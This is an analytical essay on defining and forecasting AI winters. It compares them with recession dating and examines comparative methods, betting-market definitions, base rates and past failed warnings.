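NBER's committee judges whether a decline is a recession by how deep it is, how widely it spreads and how long it lasts. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* calls these three criteria "somewhat interchangeable". Each must be met to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The committee counted the 2020 slump as a recession, although it lasted only two months, because it was so deep and affected so much of the economy.

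Hendler's conditions might work this way too, with a very steep cut in funding compensating for a low level of disowning. Wilson's summary can't show whether they do, because it describes a winter in which all three conditions were present. To find out which condition was dispensable, researchers would need a case in which one was missing.

### One winter fits many lists

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill described the method of agreement, a way to find a cause by comparing cases. A political science course on MIT OpenCourseWare explains it with four pupils who turn up at the school nurse's office. They had different lunches, but all four ate coleslaw, so the coleslaw is the likely cause.

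The method works here because there are four lunches to compare. If only the first pupil had fallen ill, the pizza, juice and cookie would be as suspect as the coleslaw. The late-1980s winter is like that single pupil because it is the only AI winter nobody disputes.

Writers have also proposed many causes for the winter. Hendler gives three conditions, while Senator blames inflated claims, brittle products and the cost of upkeep. Senator adds that researchers behaved as though they could pick and choose among sponsors, which probably put off future ones. Menzies compares the boom to the dot-com boom and blames unrealistic expectations. Hendler's three conditions and Senator's three main causes alone can form 63 (2⁶ − 1) different lists of one or more causes, and the fact that a winter came doesn't by itself favour any of these lists over the others.

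The political scientist Arend Lijphart studied this problem of "many variables, small N", where N is the number of cases. According to adambrown.info's *Lijphart comparative politics and the comparative method*, he concluded in 1975 that the only two solutions were to find more cases or reduce the number of variables.

The 1970s downturn is the most obvious extra case, but what it shows depends on whether it was a winter. Senator counts it as one. If he is right, the method of agreement removes disowned successes and cheap hardware from the list of conditions, since neither appears in accounts of that decade, and falling government funding looks stronger. If Haigh is right that there was no winter, the decade shows that leading laboratories could lose government money without a general slump, which counts against falling funding as a condition.

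The method also needs some strong assumptions. Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, points out that anyone who uses it on a few cases must assume the following:

- The cause always produces its effect, rather than making it more likely.
- Nobody has made a mistake in measuring the cases.
- There is only one cause.
- The effect of one factor doesn't depend on the presence of another.

Lieberson thinks these assumptions are normally wrong for social processes. The last two fit Hendler's explanation especially poorly, because a confluence involves several causes, and each may well have been harmful only in combination with the others. The method of agreement couldn't properly test such an explanation even with a few more winters to compare.

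A single case is still worth studying closely. In slides published by NCRM, a British centre for research methods, the sociologist Charles Ragin argues that causal processes are most visible within one case, and recommends combining such evidence with comparisons between cases. The order of events in the 1980s is evidence of this kind. DARPA retreated after the bust had begun, and the cuts of the 1970s fit Hendler's delay poorly. Someone who therefore rules out government funding as a cause of the winter's start reduces the possible lists from 63 to 31, which is real progress but still leaves far too many to pick out one.

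### Looking for winters that did not come

The MIT course also gives a "golden rule" for choosing cases, which is not to select them by their outcome. A researcher who studied only wars might find that a border dispute came before every one of them, and never notice how many border disputes ended peacefully. Hendler's list has the same weakness because he began with a winter and asked what had come before it. It leaves out any period in which the same things happened and no winter followed.

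In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon recommends comparing conditional probabilities instead. For AI, this means comparing how often a winter follows when the conditions hold with how often one follows when they don't. One of his examples is Barbara Geddes's criticism of Theda Skocpol's claim linking revolutions to foreign threats. Whether such a criticism succeeds depends on whether the claim is that threats always lead to revolution or only make it more likely. A threatened country that had no revolution refutes only the stronger claim. By the same reasoning, one period with Hendler's conditions and no winter would refute Ben's rule but only slightly weaken Carla's.

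There are some promising periods to examine, at least for single conditions:

- In the 1970s government money for leading laboratories fell, and interest in AI grew.
- In the 1990s and 2000s recognition was poor, because software vendors and neural network researchers mostly avoided the name "AI".
- In the 2010s graphics chips made suitable hardware cheap and easy to own, and a boom followed.

The middle example depends on when the late-1980s winter ended. If it ended in 1993, a long period of poor recognition passed without a new winter. If the winter lasted two decades, as Haigh thinks, most of that period falls inside it, so the period isn't evidence that poor recognition is harmless.

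A proper search would have to set its thresholds before anyone looked at outcomes. Researchers could divide the 70 years since 1956 into 14 five-year periods and judge each condition from budgets, hardware price lists and the names that companies and scientists gave their work. Ideally, the people judging a period would not know what happened next. That is difficult because the history is so well known, but each person could work from undated documents about a single condition.

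Counting one more downturn as a winter could still change the results considerably. Suppose the conditions held in four of the 14 American periods, and the only winter followed one of those four. A winter would then have followed 25 percent of the periods with the conditions and none of the ten without them. If the researchers also counted the 1970s downturn as a winter, and it followed a period without the conditions, the rate for those ten periods would rise from 0 to 10 percent. Adding other countries would help, but less than adding the same number of independent cases, because countries share ideas, researchers and investors.

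Other fields could supply more cases. At the 1984 panel, a mathematician in the audience recalled that universities could not produce enough mathematics PhDs in the early 1960s, but that by the end of the decade many new PhDs could not find jobs in the subject (McDermott et al.). He thought that most high-technology fields went through such cycles. If he was right, slumps may be common enough that a field can have one without any special set of causes.

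### Observers with a stake

Many of the people best placed to judge the conditions stand to gain from one answer. An AI company that needs to raise money wants investors to believe that no winter is coming. So does an investor who owns its shares, while a short seller would profit if others feared one. Critics who predicted a collapse years ago have their reputations to protect. A university researcher has reason to stress budget cuts when talking to Congress and the field's successes when applying for a grant. Wilson warns more generally that wealthy interests can distort research on language technology and may influence entire institutions.

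Having a stake in the answer can affect which rule people choose, as well as how they read the evidence. Journalists in most countries announce a recession when the economy has shrunk for two quarters in a row. *The Economic Impact of Recession Announcements* (Eggers, Ellison and Lee, 2020) traces this rule to Arthur Okun, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, who reportedly saw that it would let the government deny that a recession was happening. Okun later called it an "empirical characterization rather than a definition", but by 1970 the Financial Times was calling it the official definition. The rule was useful despite its convenient origin, but such an origin is a good reason to ask who proposed a threshold, and when.

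People's interests don't always predict what they will say. On the 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted that government funding would continue, as one might expect of a government funder. But Roger Schank warned of disaster even though he had just started a software company.

People also generalise from the part of the field that they know. John McDermott, who expected disappointed sponsors to learn better and carry on, went through four mistaken beliefs they might hold: that AI could do almost anything, that a day's training was enough to build a system, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never make mistakes. His main customer, DEC, had been cautious from the start and had got a system that worked. An audience member objected that much of the big money was going to companies whose staff had only read a book and taken a tutorial, and that those companies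 did have high expectations. Both could have been honest, because they had met different customers.

This kind of bias is harder to allow for than a financial interest, because people don't think to disclose it. Haigh suggests in Communications of the ACM that it may also explain why many people remember the 1970s as a winter.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction of an AI winter may affect the people who decide whether one happens. The best evidence that such announcements matter comes from recessions. Researchers can't announce recessions at random, but the two-quarter rule, which defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of contraction, creates a similar experiment. Eggers and colleagues looked at countries whose economies had shrunk in one quarter and hardly changed in the next. The press announced a recession if the second figure was just below zero but not if it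 was just above, although the economies were in practically the same state.

The announcement seems to have lowered consumer confidence and reduced growth in household spending by as much as one percentage point that quarter. Eggers and colleagues think this was most likely because people who don't follow growth figures took the word "recession" as news. People may also have cut back because they expected others to. Such announcements could be wrong. The British press reported a recession in April 2012, but figures revised over a year later showed that there hadn't been one.

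The label "AI winter" could affect funders in a similar way, though the comparison isn't exact. Large investors and government agencies follow AI more closely than households follow growth figures, so they learn less from the label. But they may care more about each other's reactions, because a startup that needs new money every 18 months is a bad investment if nobody else will fund the next round, however good its technology is.

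An honest forecast is harder to publish when the forecast itself can scare away funders. Suppose the chance of a winter is 10 percent if nobody mentions one, and every two percentage points in a published forecast add one point to the real chance. A forecast of 40 percent would then produce a real chance of 30 percent, and a forecast of 10 percent would produce 15. Only a forecast of 20 percent would be accurate. If funders followed each other closely enough, a confident forecast of either a winter or continued growth could come true because it was published.

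A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Drew McDermott organised the 1984 panel to make sure the winter didn't happen, and Hendler wrote his 2008 editorial for the same reason. Suppose the chance of a winter is 40 percent without any warning, and that for every two percentage points in a forecast, people take enough precautions to lower the chance by one point. A forecast of 40 percent would then lower the real chance to 20 percent. If no winter came, critics would call the forecaster an alarmist, perhaps unfairly. Whether a forecast came true is therefore a poor guide to whether the forecaster understood the conditions, unless we also know how people reacted to the forecast.

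### How much of this is really subjective?

The "subjectivity" that Wilson sees in assessing the conditions covers several different problems:

| Question | Why people disagree | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| How much federal AI money reached researchers in 2026? | Official totals leave out delays and cancellations | Grant records |
| Does a 5 percent fall in funding count? | The word "falling" has no threshold | An agreed rule |
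| Did Hendler mean that AI companies lost sales or that laboratories lost standing? | Summaries of his argument differ | His full text, or asking him |
| Does a winter need all three conditions? | Only one winter is undisputed | More cases |

Only where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement in principle. With enough work, someone could find out how much money reached researchers. What Hendler meant is also a matter of fact, though learning it wouldn't show that he was right. Whether a winter needs all three conditions is a factual question too, but the evidence to settle it may never exist.

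People can also make firm statements using vague terms. NBER's committee uses six main monthly measures, including employment, income and industrial production, without fixed weights or a formula. To decide whether the recessions of 1980 and 1981 were a single recession, it judged how strongly the economy had recovered in between. Yet it has not had to change a date since it was founded in 1978. Some of this consistency may come from having the same chair, Robert Hall, for 46 years, and from trying to keep decisions in line with earlier ones. Still, a group of informed people has applied a vague concept for decades without the results looking arbitrary.

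A mechanical rule is faster than the committee's judgment and easier to check, but it makes cruder mistakes. The two-quarter rule misses the American recession of 2001, when output did not shrink for two consecutive quarters, and it identified the British recession that later disappeared when the figures were revised. The committee avoids such errors by waiting. It has taken 4 to 12 months to announce the start of a recession and 8 to 21 months to announce the end.

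Either approach could work for Hendler's conditions. A committee could agree on which budgets to follow and then rule, about a year after the fact, on whether government funding for AI had fallen. Its job would be harder than NBER's because official statistics on AI are newer, less frequent and easier to inflate by relabelling, but better records could correct many of these faults in the data. Wilson is right that assessing the conditions takes judgement, but he goes too far if he means that the need for judgement by itself rules out a firm answer.

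The comparison with recessions fails because NBER's criteria define a recession, whereas Hendler's conditions are supposed causes of a winter. If the NBER committee finds a deep, widespread and lasting decline, it has found a recession. A committee could find all three of Hendler's conditions present without establishing that a winter would follow. That depends on whether Hendler was right about the 1980s and whether the same causes would have the same effect in a field that now gets most of its money from companies.

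## Would a precise definition of an AI winter make it possible to forecast one?

A forecaster can predict an AI winter directly, without settling whether Hendler's conditions are present. This requires a definition that people would apply the same way even if they disagreed about everything else. Several such definitions exist, most of them written for bets.

### Definitions written for forecasts

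*The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the simplest definition, a fall of at least 50 percent in annual global investment in AI. Its author, who worked on AI governance and expected to lose that job if a winter came, estimated a 5 percent chance of one by 2030.

Most of the others come from two websites. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as a probability. Many of their questions are about a bursting "AI bubble" rather than a winter:

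- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* requires at least three big financial news outlets to call a sustained downturn an AI crash or something similar. Three leading AI companies must also lose 30 percent of their share price and stay down for three months, or venture funding for AI must drop. The probability was 39 percent on 19 April 2026.
- Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* requires a 20 percent fall in the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Tesla), or a 15 percent fall in the Nasdaq-100 index that the press blames on AI. The probability was 25 percent on 25 March 2026.
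- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date* ignores causes. A fund that holds the seven shares must lose 35 percent within ten trading days.
- Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* requires action meant to pause AI and at least 12 months without an apparent rise in capabilities. The probability was 24 percent on 13 September 2025.

In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a crash in the Magnificent Seven before 2027 a 25 percent chance. Other people have bet on whether any of a group of AI researchers will claim that a winter has begun, in a question listed with Manifold's *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief*. In September 2024, the probability was 42 percent for a claim before 2028 and 65 percent for one before 2030.

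A LessWrong commenter in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* expected an "AI winter" with at least 80 percent confidence. The commenter used the term to mean a large fall in AI investment and share prices within five years, lasting at least three months.

These forecasts have different deadlines, so the table converts each probability p over t years into a yearly probability, 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t), assuming the risk is the same every year.

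| What has to happen | Deadline | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI investment halves | 2030 | 5% (2023) | 0.7% |
| Deliberate pause, with no rise in capabilities for 12 months | End of 2030 | 24% (September 2025) | 5% |
| A listed researcher claims there is a winter | Before 2028 | 42% (September 2024) | 15% |
| AI shares or venture funding fall and the press calls it a crash | End of 2027 | 39% (April 2026) | 25% |
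| AI investment and shares fall a lot for three months | Within five years | 80% or more | 28% or more |
| Magnificent Seven fall 20%, or Nasdaq-100 falls 15% because of AI | End of 2026 | 25% (March 2026) | 31% |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of more than forty, but the forecasters may not disagree much about AI. Share prices can lose a fifth of their value in an ordinary bad year, while a halving of all AI investment would be a historic collapse. The essay's author and the LessWrong commenter both say they are forecasting an AI winter, but they could both be right if there is a bad three months and investment doesn't halve.

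Bettors gave a 24 percent chance of a deliberate AI winter by the end of 2030, while the essay gave a 5 percent chance of a winter of any kind by then, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. The forecasts were made more than two years apart, but they also define a winter differently. AI capabilities could stand still for a year while companies kept spending.

A carefully worded forecasting question can still contain a mistake. The title of Manifold's *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat, will humans deliberately cause* suggests that the market estimates the chance of a deliberate winter if polls show that people fear AI. Under its rules, however, the answer is "yes" only if polls show this fear and a deliberate winter follows, so the market's 18 percent is the chance of both. If the polls had a 50 percent chance of showing this fear, that would imply a 36 percent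 chance of a deliberate winter if they did.

In *likely be an AI crash*, Remmelt offered a one-year bet on the Effective Altruism Forum but had trouble defining a crash. He wondered whether it should mean a 40 percent slump in venture investment in AI startups, a 30 percent slump in LLM subscriptions, data-centre companies unable to pay their debts, or a majority vote on the forum. He would pay $3,125 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was one. He said these odds implied a 12.5 percent chance of a crash, but the break-even chance is 3,125 ÷ 28,125, or 11.1 percent. That difference is small compared with the effect of choosing a different threshold. He had earlier guessed 40 percent without any criteria in mind, and said he would lower that estimate once he had to specify some.

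An index can combine several indicators. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked Metaculus users to predict such an index for the end of 2021. Their forecast of −0.632 looks fairly close to the result of −0.5. But readers have to look up the formula to tell whether −0.5 means AI was doing well or badly, so the index is harder to understand than a simple criterion such as investment halving.

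### The fall in AI shares as a test

All these probabilities date from before AI shares began to fall in October 2026. That fall shows how much the wording matters. By late November, Nvidia, Oracle and Micron had all fallen by more than the 30 percent that the 2028 market requires, but they had not stayed down for the required three months.

The 2026 market is harder to settle. It requires a "sustained" fall in the Magnificent Seven "during any consecutive 3-month period in 2026", which could mean that the fall must last three months or only that it must happen within three months. A fall that began on 6 October might count under the second reading but not under the first, because the year would end too soon. The rules also don't specify whether Nvidia should weigh more than a smaller company in the average.

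In *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a user of the RAND Forecasting Initiative proposed using a 30 percent fall in shares "such as Nvidia, Anthropic" as the test. Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until 19 November 2026, about two weeks after those elections, so this otherwise sensible test included a company with no public share price to check.

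By the essay's definition, there is no winter yet. The biggest technology companies were still planning to spend more in 2026 than in 2025, and nobody had reported worldwide investment falling by anything close to half.

### Would these definitions have found the earlier winters?

A definition should at least identify the late-1980s winter. The next table shows how each kind of indicator changed in three periods. Many entries are missing because nobody kept a consistent count.

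| Indicator | 1970s | Late 1980s | After the dot-com crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government funding | Fell at leading laboratories, total unknown | DARPA's programme reached $400 million in 1988 but stopped new AI spending | No comparable series |
| AI society membership or conference attendance | Membership rose | Attendance fell from 1986 | Attendance had stopped falling by about 1999 |
| "Artificial intelligence" in print | Rose | Peaked, then began a long decline | Still falling in 2010 |
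| Publications | No series | Rose in South Korea | No series |
| Private investment in AI | Hardly any to lose | Fell, total unknown | No separate series |
| Share prices | Few or no AI shares | No index of AI shares | Seven big technology companies lost 52% on average in 2000 |

The 1970s downturn counts as a winter only if the definition is based on government funding. Haigh's membership figures and the use of the phrase in print both suggest it was not one. It also would not count under a definition that required both funding and interest to fall. The essay's definition excludes it too, because there was too little private investment to halve.

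Conference attendance is the clearest indicator of the late-1980s winter, since it fell for about thirteen years. Anyone relying on the total budget of DARPA's main programme in 1988 would have wrongly concluded that there was no winter. The essay's test is hard to apply because there is no 1988 figure to compare with the estimate of $1 billion in commercial investment for 1985. Product sales at Symbolics fell by 45 percent between 1986 and 1988. If the whole industry had shrunk at that rate, the one undisputed winter would have fallen just short of a 50 percent threshold in its second year.

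The dot-com crash causes the opposite problem. A rule based only on the share prices of big technology companies would count it as an AI winter, yet histories of AI seldom list one for 2000. Haigh's two-decade slump includes those years, but it began long before the crash. The 2028 market avoids this mistake by excluding general downturns and basing its result on whether the press blames AI, but the result then depends on journalists' choice of words. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* suggests a stricter version, in which five named publications would all have to say that an AI bubble had popped. One cautious editor could then prevent a "yes", no matter how far AI companies had fallen.

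A large fall also means little if it is brief or affects only a small part of the field, as the Air Force's 1965 cut to machine translation did.

Researchers have much better records for the current boom. AI Index (2018), an annual collection of statistics on the field, covers venture funding for startups, conference attendance and the number of undergraduates studying AI. Future historians will be able to check whether a slump affected all three, but they won't be able to compare it properly with the 1970s because nobody can now collect the same figures for that decade.

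### A base rate from 70 years

Forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before. With so few winters to count, a simple frequency is unreliable, so they may use Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened s times in n years, the rule puts its chance in the next year at

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule in effect adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without, so it never gives a chance of exactly zero or one. This is sensible when the record is short.

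The field of AI is 70 years old, counting from 1956. If only the late-1980s winter counts, the chance that a winter starts next year is 2 ÷ 72, or about 2.8 percent. If the 1970s downturn counts too, it is 3 ÷ 72, or about 4.2 percent. Over ten years, the same method gives 23 percent with one past winter and 33 percent with two, so whether the 1970s downturn counts changes the ten-year estimate by about ten percentage points.

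These figures are better than nothing, but they don't deserve much trust. The starting year is partly arbitrary. AI hardly existed as an industry before 1980, so someone forecasting a commercial slump could reasonably start counting there. One winter in 46 years gives 2 ÷ 48, or 4.2 percent, which is the same result as counting two winters since 1956.

The rule also gives every year the same chance of starting a winter, although a new winter can't start during an old one and presumably has to follow a boom. If the last winter lasted two decades, as Haigh thinks, a winter could have started in only about 50 years, which raises the yearly chance to 3.8 percent. Even then, the rule gives the same chance for a quiet year as for one in which AI shares have just lost half their value.

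Even if all the assumptions were right, one event would be too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. The 90 percent range around the 2.8 percent estimate runs from about 0.5 to 6.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a winter anywhere from about once every 200 years to about once every 15.

The essay's estimate of 5 percent by 2030 is well below these base rates. Laplace's rule, with one past winter, gives about 17 percent for a seven-year period. The author went lower mainly because AI in 2023 gave impressive results and had more users than expert systems ever did. This is a fair argument, but it relies heavily on one difference between the booms. Also, a halving of investment is not quite the event that historians counted as a winter.

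### Warnings that no winter followed

People have warned of a new AI winter repeatedly since the 2000s. Hendler based his 2008 warning on public funding, but the neural-network boom had other sources, and cheap graphics chips and large collections of labelled images helped it.

Ten years later, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that scientists feared another winter mainly because of self-driving cars. Elon Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019, and Ford for 2021. The magazine was right that these dates looked increasingly doubtful, but the missed deadlines did not stop investment in AI, or even in self-driving cars. According to *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, companies working on autonomous vehicles raised more than $12 billion in 2021,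 above their yearly average for the previous decade.

*AI Winter Sets In* describes the fear of a collapse in funding, but it also cites an estimate that venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, over 70 percent more than in 2017. That growth was weak reassurance, because Symbolics had also grown before its decline after 1986.

By the end of 2019, some critics thought the winter had begun. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* (2019) treated the gloom of panellists at a leading AI conference as vindication of its author's forecast of a winter a year earlier. It also noted that the ideas behind neural networks were more than 70 years old. This was true, but the transformer, which built on those ideas and later made LLMs possible, was only two years old. Forecasters can learn what frustrates researchers from the mood at a conference, but they can't reliably use it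 to predict what researchers will build next.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more useful kind of prediction that December. According to Bayesian Investor's *Another AI Winter?* (2019), he predicted that the number of employees at the AI company DeepMind would fall by roughly 20 percent within a year, though the post warns that this was not exactly what he said. Such a forecast has a number and a deadline, so it can turn out wrong. But one company may shrink or grow for reasons unrelated to AI as a whole. Bayesian Investor would rather have tracked spending on computing power.

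Vanian concluded in *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (Fortune, September 2021) that the feared AI winter had not come.

One misleading sign of an AI winter came on 6 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked whether nearly ten years of hype were about to end in another winter. It argued that neural networks did well on static tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, but badly in situations that change over time. They had largely failed to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic, full self-driving remained out of reach, and healthcare had gained less than people expected.

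All three disappointments were real. But several pages before discussing a winter, the same paper describes how well GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could write, and suggests that transformers might be among the biggest innovations of the decade. The paper therefore contained the most important information, but its discussion of a winter focused on problems with the most famous unfinished projects. The next source of demand was a text generator that few people outside the field had tried. However, the paper only asked a question and gave no probability for the answer.

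Warnings of an AI winter continued after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 the investor William Eden predicted one, and *The Prospect of an AI Winter* was a reply to him. Eden thought that AI was too unreliable for the most valuable work, that computer hardware was running out of room to improve, and that AI cost too much. Analysts had told him that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, and he argued that no search business could accept that. The cost argument was probably his weakest, because the price of a fixed level of AI ability has since fallen several-fold a year.

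The essay's forecast about the winter has been right so far, but its forecast about profits was too optimistic. It predicted that ChatGPT and many similar models would be profitable within one or two years, yet OpenAI still spent far more than it earned in 2025. ChatGPT might have been profitable excluding the cost of developing new models, but investors have to pay for that too. Companies therefore kept raising money without the profits that both sides of the argument had treated as important.

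More warnings came in the autumn of 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) noted that Nvidia's share price had risen 16-fold in three years. Fortune (2025) called hype the first prerequisite for an AI winter and compared recent claims by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with older ones, including Marvin Minsky's 1970 promise of a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Hype is a poor guide to timing, however. Fortune's other historical example is from 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt said his neural networks would eventually copy themselves and become conscious. Even by the earliest dating, the first winter did not begin until sixteen years later.

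### Reassurance that was wrong

Optimists have made mistakes too. In 1984, Ron Ohlander wrongly ruled out a repeat of DARPA's 1970s cut. He knew the agency's plans, but plans made during a boom are weak evidence of what a sponsor will do afterwards.

In 1988, Raj Reddy suggested that the winter might already be over. His suggestion is more striking because conference attendance had been falling for two years by then. Someone who followed only DARPA's total budget would have had reason to agree with him.

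The failed warnings outnumber these failed reassurances, but that doesn't prove that the people who gave warnings were bad forecasters. If someone correctly saw that the chance of a winter had risen from 3 percent a year to 10, there would still be a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of no winter over the next five years, and the warning would then look foolish. A more serious problem is that most of these writers gave no probability and no deadline, so nobody can tell whether they were unlucky or wrong.

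The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided this problem by attaching dates to his predictions in January 2018 and grading them every year. His *Predictions Scorecard* listed academic "rumblings" about the limits of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) as already happening. A year later he could point to plenty of papers on the subject. He was right about the criticism, but investment kept growing.

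### What precision gains and what it loses

With a precisely defined question, people can settle who was right. They also have to notice when they were predicting different things, as Remmelt did when he tried to turn his guess into a bet. Without a definition, people can defend a pessimistic or optimistic forecast by counting a bad quarter as a winter or dismissing ten bad years as a pause.

A precise definition can't make a rare event easy to predict. Suppose one forecaster thinks winters start in 2.8 percent of years and another thinks they start in 5.6 percent. Over 70 years, the first would expect about two winters and the second about four, but chance could easily produce either number, whichever forecaster was right. Forecasters learn faster from events that happen often, such as 30 percent falls in AI shares. But such falls are much less important than a winter, and someone could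 become good at predicting them without knowing what makes sponsors abandon a field for a decade.

The essay's definition could also miss things that people care about. Its author conceded in the comments that a 50 percent fall covers more than the word "winter" does. The definition would count it as a winter if investment halved in 2027 and recovered in 2028, but not if investment fell by 40 percent and stayed there for ten years, even though the longer fall would hurt laboratories far more.

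A worldwide investment total would barely reflect Hendler's first condition either. American federal funding for AI research is about $4 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the $252 billion that companies invested in AI in 2024. Congress could cut all of it without bringing the total much closer to a 50 percent fall. Investment could also fall sharply without a winter. If data centres became much cheaper to build, companies could spend far less while researchers had more computing power than before.

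A better definition might require investment to stay at least 50 percent below its peak for three years while conference attendance also fell. This would exclude short crashes and deliberate pauses, and fit the usual meaning of "winter" better than any of the betting questions. But if investment halved in 2027, nobody could confirm a winter until early 2030, by which time many researchers would already have lost their grants or jobs.
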